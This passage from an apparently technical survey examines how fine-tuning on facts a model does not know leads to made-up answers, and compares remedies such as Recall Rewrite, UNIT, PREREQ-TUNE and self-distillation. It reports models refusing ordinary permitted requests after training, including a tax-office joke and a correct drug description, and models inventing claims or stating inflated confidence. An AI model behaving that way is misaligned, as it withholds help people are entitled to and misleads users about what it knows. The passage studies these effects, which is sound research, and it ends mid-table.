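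Shen and colleagues found less of a difference remaining after fine-tuning between questions the model could answer and questions it could not. When they plotted the model's internal activity, the two groups overlapped. The plot showed only a couple of directions in a space with thousands, though, so a classifier might still have found a difference. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) supports their finding, reporting that standard training on new facts can severely disturb a model's sense of whether it knows an answer. Its proposed method has the model write its own response, corrects only the wrong part, and trains on that part alone.

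If the signal survives, developers can repair bluffing cheaply with a few well-chosen refusals. If it does not, they must protect it during fine-tuning.

### Whether the prompt could carry the fact

Schulman's explanation plainly predicts that putting the fact into the prompt would help, because the model could then copy it.

The same prediction also follows from interference. In the formula for Milan, the size of the push depends on $u_a-\bar u$, the difference between the new answer and what the model already predicts. If the answer is in the prompt, the model already predicts it, so this difference is close to zero and training changes little. The model would not memorise the fact, and memorising caused the damage in both Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and the replication.

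The explanations make different predictions when a prompt leaves out needed information. Suppose an annotator forgets to paste in an order record but gives the delivery day in the response. The interference explanation predicts little harm, because order numbers don't resemble anything the model needs to remember. The weak form of the habit explanation predicts that the example will teach the model to make up delivery days. An annotator's omissions would therefore matter much more for bluffing than for forgetting.

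Nobody seems to have tested the remedy on facts sorted in this way. The main experiments here all used questions without added context. The closest test is in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, where context written by GPT-3.5 reduced the damage.

Teaching the facts beforehand has more support. The known and unknown people in Dang and colleagues' study differed only in whether the model had been trained on their biographies before fine-tuning, yet only the fine-tuning set about unknown people did damage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which compares ways of fitting real training answers to what a model knows, describes an earlier method that also teaches relevant facts through further pretraining before SFT. This approach puts the missing facts in the model's weights instead of the prompt. It suits stable facts such as film titles, but a shop cannot retrain its model each time a parcel's location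 changes.

A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could take Kaplan and colleagues' invented places, both those with realistic names and those with random ones, and fine-tune one copy of a model with each fact stated in the prompt and another without. They would then test both copies on real places, to measure forgetting, and on places that neither had seen in training, to measure how often they make up answers. The prompts about unfamiliar places would have to leave out any supporting facts.

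## Rewriting volunteers' answers to fit what a model knows

A model either knows the answer to a question about one town or doesn't. The answers that people write for a chat assistant are harder to sort, because one paragraph can mix facts the model knows well with facts it never learned. In *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues sorted a whole set of such answers claim by claim and then rewrote them.

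The researchers took the first exchange of each English conversation in OASST1, a dataset released with *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) in which volunteers wrote the assistant's replies. This gave them 3,468 prompts with answers. A prompt such as "what is dark matter" contains none of the facts in the volunteer's answer, so a model has to get them from its weights.

### Questioning the model before training it

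The researchers call their method Recall Rewrite. The base model's only part in it is to answer questions, and GPT-5 mini does the rest:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the volunteer's answer into single claims, leaving out whatever the prompt already states.
2. It sets aside claims that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions and inferences from the prompt. These always stay in the answer.
3. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the conversation. The base model answers each question twice.
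4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. It rewrites the volunteer's answer without the claims that the base model failed to recall. If too little remains, it writes a refusal instead.

Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that support the claim, and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

$$\#\{j: e_j\ge 1\}\ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j: d_j\ge 1\}\le 2.$$

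The rule requires support from at least two questions because a single question may give the answer away. It allows contradictions on up to two questions because a vague question can have several correct answers.

One volunteer wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model Qwen 3 4B answered 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times. The volunteer was right, but the rewritten answer omits the 85% figure. Another volunteer identified a lyric as part of "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. Qwen could identify "Dear Prudence" as a Beatles song, but it attributed the lyric to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the rewrite replaced the volunteer's answer with a refusal.

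The average answer contained 18.5 claims, about 11.5 of which required factual knowledge. Qwen recalled 79.4% of these knowledge-dependent claims, and OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, recalled 80.7%. Qwen therefore failed to recall about 2.4 claims per answer on average, and about two thirds of the answers contained at least one such claim. An annotator would need to add only a few missing facts to each prompt, but couldn't identify them by reading the answers. For example, nobody could tell from the text that the model needed to be given the 85% figure and the source of the lyric, but not who recorded "Dear Prudence".

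Most of the rewriting was light. For Qwen, 302 answers became refusals, and the median length of the others was 97% of the original.

The same test would presumably remove the delivery day from the shop's old replies, since no base model could recall it. This would happen even if the support agent had forgotten using the order record, because the test depends only on what the model can recall.

### True claims lost and false claims avoided

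The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones. Each copy then wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, such as medicines, landmarks and software, from a test called WildHalu. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia or web search results.

| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims (approximate) | Share supported |
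|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.2% |

(The numbers of false claims follow from the last column and the number of supported claims.)

On the biographies, training on rewritten answers led the model to make about 7,000 fewer false claims and about 2,500 fewer true ones. On WildHalu, it led to only about 1,300 fewer false claims and about 1,900 fewer true ones. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile where the model knows little, but where it already knows most of what it writes, rewriting is worthwhile only if a false claim does considerably more harm than a true one does good.

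Becker and colleagues also report a score that treats a refusal as fully supported, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies. A model that refused every request would score 100. The share of supported claims is a better guide, but refusals raise it too, because a model mostly refuses to write about people it would have got wrong. When both copies wrote a biography of the same person, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, or 49% true. The copy trained on the rewritten answers averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56% true. So about 12 of the 20 percentage points gained in the share of supported claims came from refusing to write about certain people, and about 8 from writing more accurate biographies of the rest.

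Most of those refusals were sensible, because for 224 of the 252 people, less than 40% of what the other copy wrote was true. For example, the other copy described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent contest. The refusal replaced a mostly correct biography only for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Brazilian president. There were more of these mistakes on WildHalu, where the copy trained on rewritten answers refused to describe Lovenox, a blood thinner, although all 21 claims in the other copy's description were correct.

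The model also learned to refuse requests that need hardly any knowledge. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly creative ones such as writing a joke about a man who works at the tax office. The training data had included refusals of this kind. In 7 of the 302 cases, GPT-5 mini had written a refusal without removing any claims, and one of these refusals replaced correct reasoning about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten a pizza.

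Another test, UnknownBench, includes ordinary questions in which some nouns have been replaced with invented ones. Refusals of these questions, which should be refused, rose from 50.7% to 79.1%. But refusals of the matching answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to about 47%. General ability hardly suffered, with the average score over four tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions falling from 69.8 to 68.9.

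### Whether the unknown claims were to blame

Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds refusals, so this comparison cannot show which of the two changed the model's behaviour. To separate them, the researchers built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims the other 1,777 answers kept.

| Known share of knowledge-dependent claims | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share supported (biographies) | Share supported (WildHalu) |
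|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The large gap between the first row and the others is good evidence that unknown claims in the demonstrations do harm, as Gekhman and colleagues had found with single facts. But accuracy was practically the same whether half or all of the claims were unknown, and the last row should be clearly worst if harm rose steadily with the number of unknown claims. However, the answers in the last row were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5 in the first row, and the researchers did not control for this.

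The refusals may explain the pattern. The first set has refusals where the model lacks the facts and confident answers where it has them, so the model can learn to base its refusals on its own knowledge. The other sets also include confident answers built on facts the model lacks, and after training on them it refused almost nothing, even though they contain the same 302 refusals. Kang, Wallace and colleagues saw something similar when they placed refusals at random.

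Removing the unknown claims was not enough by itself either. In another run, the researchers kept the standard filter but included only 100 refusals in the training data. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims had support, compared with 56.2% for the full method and 36.0% for ordinary SFT. With fewer refusals in training, the model achieved less than half of the full method's gain over ordinary SFT.

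None of the three controlled sets had a share of known claims between 50% and 100%. That range matters most in practice, because about 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the volunteers' original answers were already known to Qwen. If most of the benefit comes in the last few percentage points before 100%, an annotator who finds nine out of ten unknown claims may gain little.

### An estimate that changes with the question

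The 79% figure depends on the rule for counting a claim as known, as well as on the model. When the researchers required support from three questions, with both answers to each agreeing, 53.6% of the same claims counted as known, compared with 84.7% when they ignored contradictions. In runs with 100 refusals each, 49.8% of claims in the biographies were supported under the strict rule and 43.2% under the lenient one. On WildHalu, the model also made fewer true claims under the strict rule (5,206 against 6,877).

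Wording also affects whether a claim passes. One volunteer wrote that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions mentioned Kraków. Of the 8,199 claims that Qwen failed to recall, 19% failed without any contradicting answers, because too few answers addressed the claim.

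Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how far storage and recall can differ. They counted each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in the source. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

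GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. So whether a model can recall a fact can depend on whether it reasons before answering.

Repeated sampling can miss facts that a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model "perfectly knows an answer" by an internal test but is unlikely to produce it even once in many attempts. Recall Rewrite would remove such a claim, which is arguably right because the model can't base an answer on a fact it cannot produce. But an annotator who supplied context instead might not need to state the fact in full, because a few sentences of familiar surrounding text could be enough for the model to produce it.

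An annotator couldn't make any of these judgements by eye, and the results apply to only one base model. Developers can reuse the claims and questions for the next model, but they have to collect its answers, judge them and rewrite the demonstrations again. The GPT-5 mini calls for Qwen cost only about $44, or 1.3 cents per demonstration. At that rate, a million demonstrations with answers no longer than these would cost about $13,000 for each base model. By comparison, researchers spent 30 hours drawing out surgeons' knowledge of one procedure. Becker and colleagues still consider the method more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large training sets, partly because good questions are harder to write for answers that combine many facts with reasoning.

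### Letting the model write its own answers

A simpler idea is to have the base model write the factual demonstrations itself, on the assumption that it will use only what it knows. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea in *FLAME* after a pilot experiment with an unexpected result. To make Llama 2 7B write more accurate biographies, they gave it relevant documents and used the improved biographies it wrote as training answers. The training prompts asked for a biography but did not include the documents.

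| Llama 2 7B | Share of claims correct | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model without documents | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents in the prompt | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written without documents | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Preference training, biographies written with documents preferred | 23.5% | 34.9 |

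The model trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate, which fits the hidden-context explanation well. Documents helped the model greatly when they were in the prompt, but when they were used only to write the training answers, the model learned to write as if it had read them. The two SFT rows differ by only 2.2 points on a test of 183 people, which is weak evidence by itself. The effect was much larger with preference training, which pushed the model towards document-based biographies and away from its own.

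FLAME keeps the human answer when a prompt needs no facts, and otherwise replaces it with answers that the base model writes after seeing five similar examples. With Llama 2 70B and human answers from OASST1, this reduced wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9.

The method did not help in two later comparisons with smaller models. For Qwen 3 4B, Becker and colleagues found that 34.0% of claims in the biographies were supported with FLAME and 36.0% with ordinary SFT. FLAME also did slightly worse than SFT in a 2025 test with Llama 3 8B, described below. The likely reason is that a model's writing is a poor guide to what it knows. A base model makes things up, a small one presumably more often, and these inventions end up in the training answers. When the 2026 researchers first removed claims that Wikipedia did not support, the share of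 supported claims rose to 42.3%.

### Filtering by confidence

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human answers but remove the claims about which the model is least confident. Their method, UNIT, does not ask questions. It looks at the probabilities the base model gives to alternative words at each point in a claim. If $M$ is the set of alternatives that keep the meaning and $C$ the set that contradict it, the confidence at token $t$ is

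$$c_t=\frac{\sum_{v\in M}p(v)}{\sum_{v\in M\cup C}p(v)}$$

and the claim's uncertainty is $1-\prod_t c_t$. In a sentence giving the population of Paris as 2 million, for example, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to "2" compared with other numbers. A choice between two phrasings with the same meaning does not count against the claim.

UNIT then removes the most uncertain quarter of all the claims. Truthfulness improved for both models tested and with every mix of training data. With one set of human-written answers, the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies rose from 50% to 71%, though its answers became less informative. Qwen 2.5 14B gained only 5 points. The cut-off is a weakness because it removes a quarter of the claims regardless of how many the model knows.

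In the 2026 comparison, UNIT raised the share of supported claims on the biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, a gain less than half as large as Recall Rewrite's. But the model made nearly 2,900 fewer false claims than after ordinary SFT while making almost as many supported ones (5,043 against 5,061), and it refused only 3 requests. On WildHalu, the number of supported claims rose slightly. A developer whose users expect an answer might well prefer UNIT.

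Wu and colleagues also tried leaving the answers intact and adding a list of the claims the model was unsure about. Models learned to produce these lists, but the lists were hardly better than chance at identifying false claims, scoring 49–55% against 50% for random guessing. Using the model's confidence alone to identify them rarely scored above 65%, even with the best possible cut-off. A model can be confident about something false or unsure about something true, so a filter that removes doubtful claims can leave in claims the model doesn't know and remove ones it does.

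*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves the training answers unchanged but reduces how strongly the model learns from them. It gives each sentence a risk score, which also counts the risk of any earlier sentence it depends on. In risky sentences, an extra term in the loss lowers the probability of a factual word, but only if the model already ranks that word first. The term therefore has no effect on an unknown fact until the model has begun to learn it, which is about when the damage started in the experiments on single facts. The researchers report that factual accuracy improved, general ability stayed largely intact, and small penalties worked best.

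### Teaching the missing facts first

The methods described so far remove or play down what the model does not know. PREREQ-TUNE, introduced by Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, supplies it, though in the model's weights instead of the prompt. The researchers add two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen base model. They train the first set on the facts that the demonstrations use, each stated in several ways, then freeze that set and train the second on the demonstrations. By the second stage, the model knows the facts in the answers, so it can learn to write a biography from memory without learning to invent one. Before anyone uses the model, the researchers remove the first set of weights and keep the second.

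For their main test, the researchers had GPT-4 invent people and write their biographies. They made several versions of each person's facts, with a separate set of fact weights for each version, so the correct biography depended on which set the model was using. They then asked the trained model about 183 real people.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Share of claims correct | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
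| SFT on real biographies | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| FLAME | 30.3% | 18.2 |
| SFT on the invented biographies | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| PREREQ-TUNE on the invented biographies | 45.3% | 16.0 |

The last two rows come close to a direct test of the hidden-context explanation. Both used the same demonstrations, but the model did badly when it lacked the facts behind them and well when it had learned those facts first. The contrast is probably sharper than it would be with ordinary data, because without the fact weights, one request had several different correct answers and nothing to indicate which was wanted, much as in the two-box game. PREREQ-TUNE also kept its coverage, with roughly seven true claims per biography, about the same as after SFT on real biographies.

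Further tests showed that the model was drawing on the fact weights. The researchers made two new sets of fact weights that disagreed about people the model had not seen in training. One set encoded Mira Telka as an astrophysicist and the other as an architect, and the model's answers matched whichever set was in place about 95% of the time. The skill weights had also stored almost none of the invented facts. Without the fact weights, the model correctly answered only 4% of questions about those facts, compared with 58% after ordinary SFT on the same data.

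PREREQ-TUNE shares the main advantage of writing everything into the prompt, which is that nobody needs to find out what the model knows. It is also less work for annotators, because software can extract the facts from their finished answers. But it can only teach facts that the answers state, not the unstated ones that led a writer to leave something out. The gain was also much smaller on short questions, from 46.4% to 47.9%. Becker and colleagues mention the method but did not include it in their comparison. They also did not try adding the unknown claims to the training prompts, although their published data list those claims for every answer.

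### What later training adds

Developers usually keep training a model after SFT, and the later training might repair the damage. The 2026 researchers could check this because OLMo 3 7B's developers published the model after each training stage.

| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Share supported (biographies) | Share supported (WildHalu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
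| Official version after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Then preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT on original OASST1 answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| Recall Rewrite on OASST1 | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

On the biographies, the later stages did more than Recall Rewrite. The official model learned to refuse when it knew little, and still made slightly more supported claims than before. On WildHalu, the later stages changed little, while Recall Rewrite raised the score by almost 5 points. The two approaches may correct different errors, but nobody has tested them together.

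This favours Schulman's view that training on a model's own answers can teach it when to hold back. In the official OLMo 3 versions, most of the improvement on biographies came from preference training. Reinforcement learning then added a further 6 points, using rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B standard preference training after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), wrong claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, while correct ones rose from 21.1 to 24.6. The model that scored the answers gave higher scores to long, detailed ones, so Llama learned to make more claims, both correct and wrong. Adding preference pairs chosen for accuracy limited the increase in wrong claims to 30.3 per biography. Using FLAME for both SFT and preference training resulted in 28.5, still well above the 19.5 after FLAME's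 SFT alone.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, also reported the opposite result. Made-up facts were more common after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, though still less common than in the original GPT-3. The measure covered only tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the text to work from, so it provides little evidence about recall. The people ranking the answers put helpfulness first during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

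## A model taught by a copy of itself that has seen the solution

Volunteers wrote the OASST1 answers, but most fine-tuning data now comes from other models, as Lambert observed. Schulman predicted that using other models' answers would not close the gap, but this is hard to test cleanly. A stronger model has learned more facts than its student, reasons better and phrases its answers differently, and any of these differences could explain a student's poor results.

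Self-distillation removes most of these differences. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model, but the teacher's prompt also includes text that the student doesn't see, usually the worked solution to a maths problem. In the simplest version, this hidden context is the only difference between them, so researchers can measure its effect by showing the teacher more or less of the solution.

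The informed copy can teach in two ways. It can write complete answers, which the student then learns by ordinary SFT from prompts without the solution. Or the student can write its own attempt, and the informed copy computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the informed copy's. As *One Symptom, Three Levers* explains, the Qwen3 models choose among about 150,000 tokens, so for an attempt of 1,024 tokens, the student and the informed copy each produce a table of roughly 1,024 by 150,000 numbers. This feedback is far more detailed than the single score of reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require a larger model.

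The hidden context here is already text, so nobody has to remember it or write it down. Supplying it when the model is in use would still be pointless, because a user who has the solution does not need the model to find it.

### Fewer doubts as more of the solution comes into view

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how an informed copy writes. They chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved only some of the time. They had the model answer each problem with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

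| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

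(The last column follows from the two before it.)

The model wrote fewer doubt words the more it saw. Much of the drop came from answers shrinking to about a seventh of their length, but the number of doubt words per 1,000 tokens also fell by about two thirds.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of its own. One copy learned from answers the model had written without help, and another from answers it had written while it could see the full solution.

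| Test | Before SFT | SFT on unaided answers | SFT on answers written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The AIME 2024 test has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little, but a fall from 54.8% to 20.2% is far too large to be chance, and scores on the other tests also fell.

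All 800 demonstrations in each set were correct, so fact-checking would not have removed any. A copy of the student wrote both sets, so the student did not have to imitate a more capable model. The harmful answers came from a writer that did not need to search for the solution, and they taught the student to skip the search too. The copy in the four-door game failed for the same reason.

### Doubt or length

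The unaided answers were also longer, at about 12,000 tokens each compared with 2,000 for the guided ones, so the unaided set contained about six times as much text to learn from. It also taught the model to work for longer. A student that stops after 2,000 tokens on a problem that needs 13,000 will fail, whether or not it uses words like "maybe".

Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt words more directly. They trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a problem and rewards those with the right final answer. In one run they penalised every doubt word, even in correct attempts. The model became less accurate than with ordinary GRPO, though it lost less accuracy than with self-distillation.

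They call this causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. The test does show that penalizing these words can do damage, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test does not show how much of the damage came from suppressing doubt and how much from shortening the answers. The two effects may not be fully separable, because "wait" often introduces a check of the previous step, and a model that avoids the word is likely to skip the check as well.

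In one of their examples, a missing check led to a wrong answer. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that two sums have given values. A self-distilled model worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and the top row's must add up to 8. It then counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the top-row condition. The correct answer is 45, which the model trained with GRPO found after rechecking its conditions several times.

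In another experiment, the researchers tried to restore the doubt by telling the informed copy to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. It then wrote 31.4 doubt words per answer instead of 8.8, still far below the 182.5 it wrote when it had not seen the solution. Students taught by this copy did slightly better than those taught by the ordinary informed copy, but still lost much of their accuracy.

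Self-distillation on the student's own attempts also reduced accuracy. When the teacher was given the full solution, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its original value, and it fell less when the teacher was given only the final write-up. The teacher's and student's probabilities differed most where the student's attempt began to express doubt, with a gap of up to 6.8 times the average at the start of "Hmm".

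The damage depended on the task. On chemistry questions, self-distillation made the answers shorter and more accurate. Those questions fell into only six main types, and the test questions resembled the training ones, whereas the maths training set had 14,000 varied problems and the tests contained new kinds. Presumably the model can learn the chemistry methods from the solutions and then no longer needs to search for them. When the researchers trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, the model also quickly got high scores on those problems with much shorter answers, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones.

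### Confidence copied from someone with the answer key

A teacher that can see the solution has good reason to be sure of its answer, but a student that copies this certainty lacks that reason. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a confidence score, such as 0.85. They offer three propositions about what happens when a student learns from an informed teacher.

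- If the extra context affects how likely the teacher is to be right, no rule that uses only the student's prompt can always reproduce that likelihood.
- The extra context makes the teacher's answers vary less than the student's information would justify. The reduction equals the mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ from the two-box game.
- Developers choose context that helps, so the teacher is right more often than the student. If the student copies the teacher's confidence, it will claim too much on average.

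The third proposition matters most in practice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model was right 30% of the time alone and 98% of the time when given the full solution. A student that learned to report the informed copy's success rate as its own would report 98% confidence while being right 30% of the time.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also conclude from the first proposition that the student's success rate is the best available estimate of the teacher's. That holds only if the teacher's success rate, averaged over the possible contexts, equals the student's. When the context is chosen to help, the teacher's average is higher, as they state in their third proposition. The best estimate of the teacher's confidence is then also high. The student can easily learn this estimate from the prompt alone, but it is too high for the student to report as its own confidence.

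Their remedy is to have the student attempt each problem several times and use software to calculate the share of correct answers. The researchers then replace the confidence statement with this share, in both the student's answer and the teacher's context. Eight attempts per problem were enough. The rest of the training stays the same, so the student still learns from the informed copy how to answer, but it learns how confident to be from its own results on these attempts.

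The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on tasks that require choosing and using software tools.

| Training | Science: stated confidence | Science: correct | Tools: stated confidence | Tools: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 31.0% | 97.1% | 64.7% |
| Teacher sees a demonstration | 97.2% | 49.1% | 99.6% | 67.6% |
| The same, with confidence replaced | 38.2% | 50.0% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
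| Teacher sees a successful attempt | 93.5% | 80.6% | 97.3% | 66.2% |
| The same, with confidence replaced | 77.0% | 80.3% | 65.2% | 70.9% |

The replacement brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy without a meaningful loss of correct answers. It also helped on unfamiliar material. After training on tool use alone, a model's average calibration error on chemistry questions was 0.358 with the replacement and 0.599 without it.

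The evidence that self-distillation causes the overconfidence is weaker. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two models on two kinds of task with two training methods. Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank, although the researchers write that self-distillation widens it. On science questions, for example, the gap for Qwen3-8B fell from 58.7 percentage points to 48.1 with one training method and 12.9 with the other.

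The models were badly overconfident before this training, and they remained about as overconfident after training without an informed teacher. In three of four comparisons, the calibration error was larger, sometimes only slightly, after GRPO, which uses no hidden solution, than after self-distillation with successful attempts. The informed teacher therefore cannot be the main source of the overconfidence in these experiments.

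One result fits the warning. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a 39.6% chance of stating higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one on the tool tasks. After it learned from a teacher that saw demonstrations, the chance fell to 8.5% because the model claimed near-certainty almost every time, so users could no longer learn anything from its stated confidence. But this measure improved in six of the eight comparisons, so the drop was not typical.

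### Two ways of matching a teacher

Theory seems to give conflicting predictions about what an informed teacher does to a student's certainty. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure the distance between the two. Let $q_z$ be the teacher's probabilities when it sees context $z$, and $p$ the student's, which cannot depend on $z$. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives different results in its two directions:

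$$\text{forward: }\ \mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q_z(a)\log\frac{q_z(a)}{p(a)},\qquad \text{reverse: }\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_z)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q_z(a)}.$$

The forward direction penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might say. It amounts to ordinary supervised learning on the teacher's answers, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes, and its best solution is the average from the two-box game. The reverse direction penalises a student for giving probability to anything the teacher would be unlikely to say. Its best solution is a geometric average,

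$$p(a)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_z P(z)\log q_z(a)\Big).$$

Suppose the prize is in box 1 with probability 60%, and a teacher who knows where it is assigns 99% probability to the right box and 1% to the other. After forward training, the student names box 1 about 60% of the time, and after reverse training, 71%. If the teacher instead assigns 99.99% to the right box, the forward figure stays at 60% but the reverse figure rises to 86%. Under reverse training, a more confident teacher therefore makes the student more confident, even though the student has learned nothing more about where the prize is.

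The reverse direction could in principle also teach a student to answer "I don't know". Suppose the boxes are equally likely, and the teacher gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and the wrong box one in a million. Forward training leaves the student answering "I don't know" 1% of the time. By the formula, reverse training would raise this to about 83%, because "I don't know" is the only answer whose probability under the teacher is never close to zero. Real training may not reach that figure, since a student that never produces this answer gets no feedback on it.

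In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) study these effects through entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. They prove that when forward training has converged,

$$H(\text{student})=H(\text{teacher})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}),$$

with every term averaged over the training text. A student that cannot match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Reverse training usually makes the student more certain than the teacher, unless the teacher is too hard to imitate.

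But a student that is less certain than its teacher may still be more certain than it was before training. Kim and colleagues measured the model's average entropy at 0.385 without the solution and 0.218 with it. Forward training towards the informed copy could leave a student at 0.3, between the two. Zucchet and Linderman report that the best settings for self-distillation offset the certainty the extra context adds.

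In experiments, the student's entropy has both fallen and risen. Kim and colleagues used a measure between forward and reverse, and their student's entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. Hossain and colleagues used a modified forward loss, and a small student's entropy reached 0.70 when it trained on all its attempts. It reached only 0.49 when the student trained mainly on successful attempts, where the teacher's extra context made less difference.

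Entropy is also a poor measure of how confident an answer sounds. SFT on the guided answers was forward training, so in theory it should have spread the student's probability over many possible answers. But nearly all the guided answers were short and assured, so the student could become less certain about which answer to give while still wording each one confidently.

### When the teacher's solution need not be right

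Several papers from autumn 2026 question how much the hidden solution contributes. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) compared teachers shown one of six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to the full reasoning, with a teacher shown no solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, training with the teacher that saw no solution raised accuracy on their main test by 1.8 percentage points. Showing the teacher a polished solution raised it by 3.1 points, and showing it the full reasoning raised it by 2.4. Even showing it the answer to a different problem raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

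In this experiment, the teacher could have something to teach even without a solution because it ran in Qwen's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before an answer. The student wrote its training attempts without this mode. The researchers suggest that this difference helped the student use abilities it already had. Much of the improvement that others attribute to the hidden solution may therefore come from the difference in mode.

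The same solutions became harmful when the student wrote its training attempts in thinking mode too. Teachers made doubt words less likely in both modes, yet the student improved when it wrote its attempts without thinking mode. Easing the pressure on such words during training hardly changed how often the student used them. Both findings count against Kim and colleagues' explanation, at least as a full account. However, thinking mode also made the attempts longer, so the training covered a different share of each one.

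In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) asked whether the solution has to be correct. They had a stronger model solve each training problem several times and kept the problems for which it produced both a right and a wrong solution. They then used these solutions either as hidden context for the teacher or as demonstrations for SFT.

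| Use of the stronger model's solutions | Change on text problems (points) | Change on problems with images (points) |
|---|---|---|
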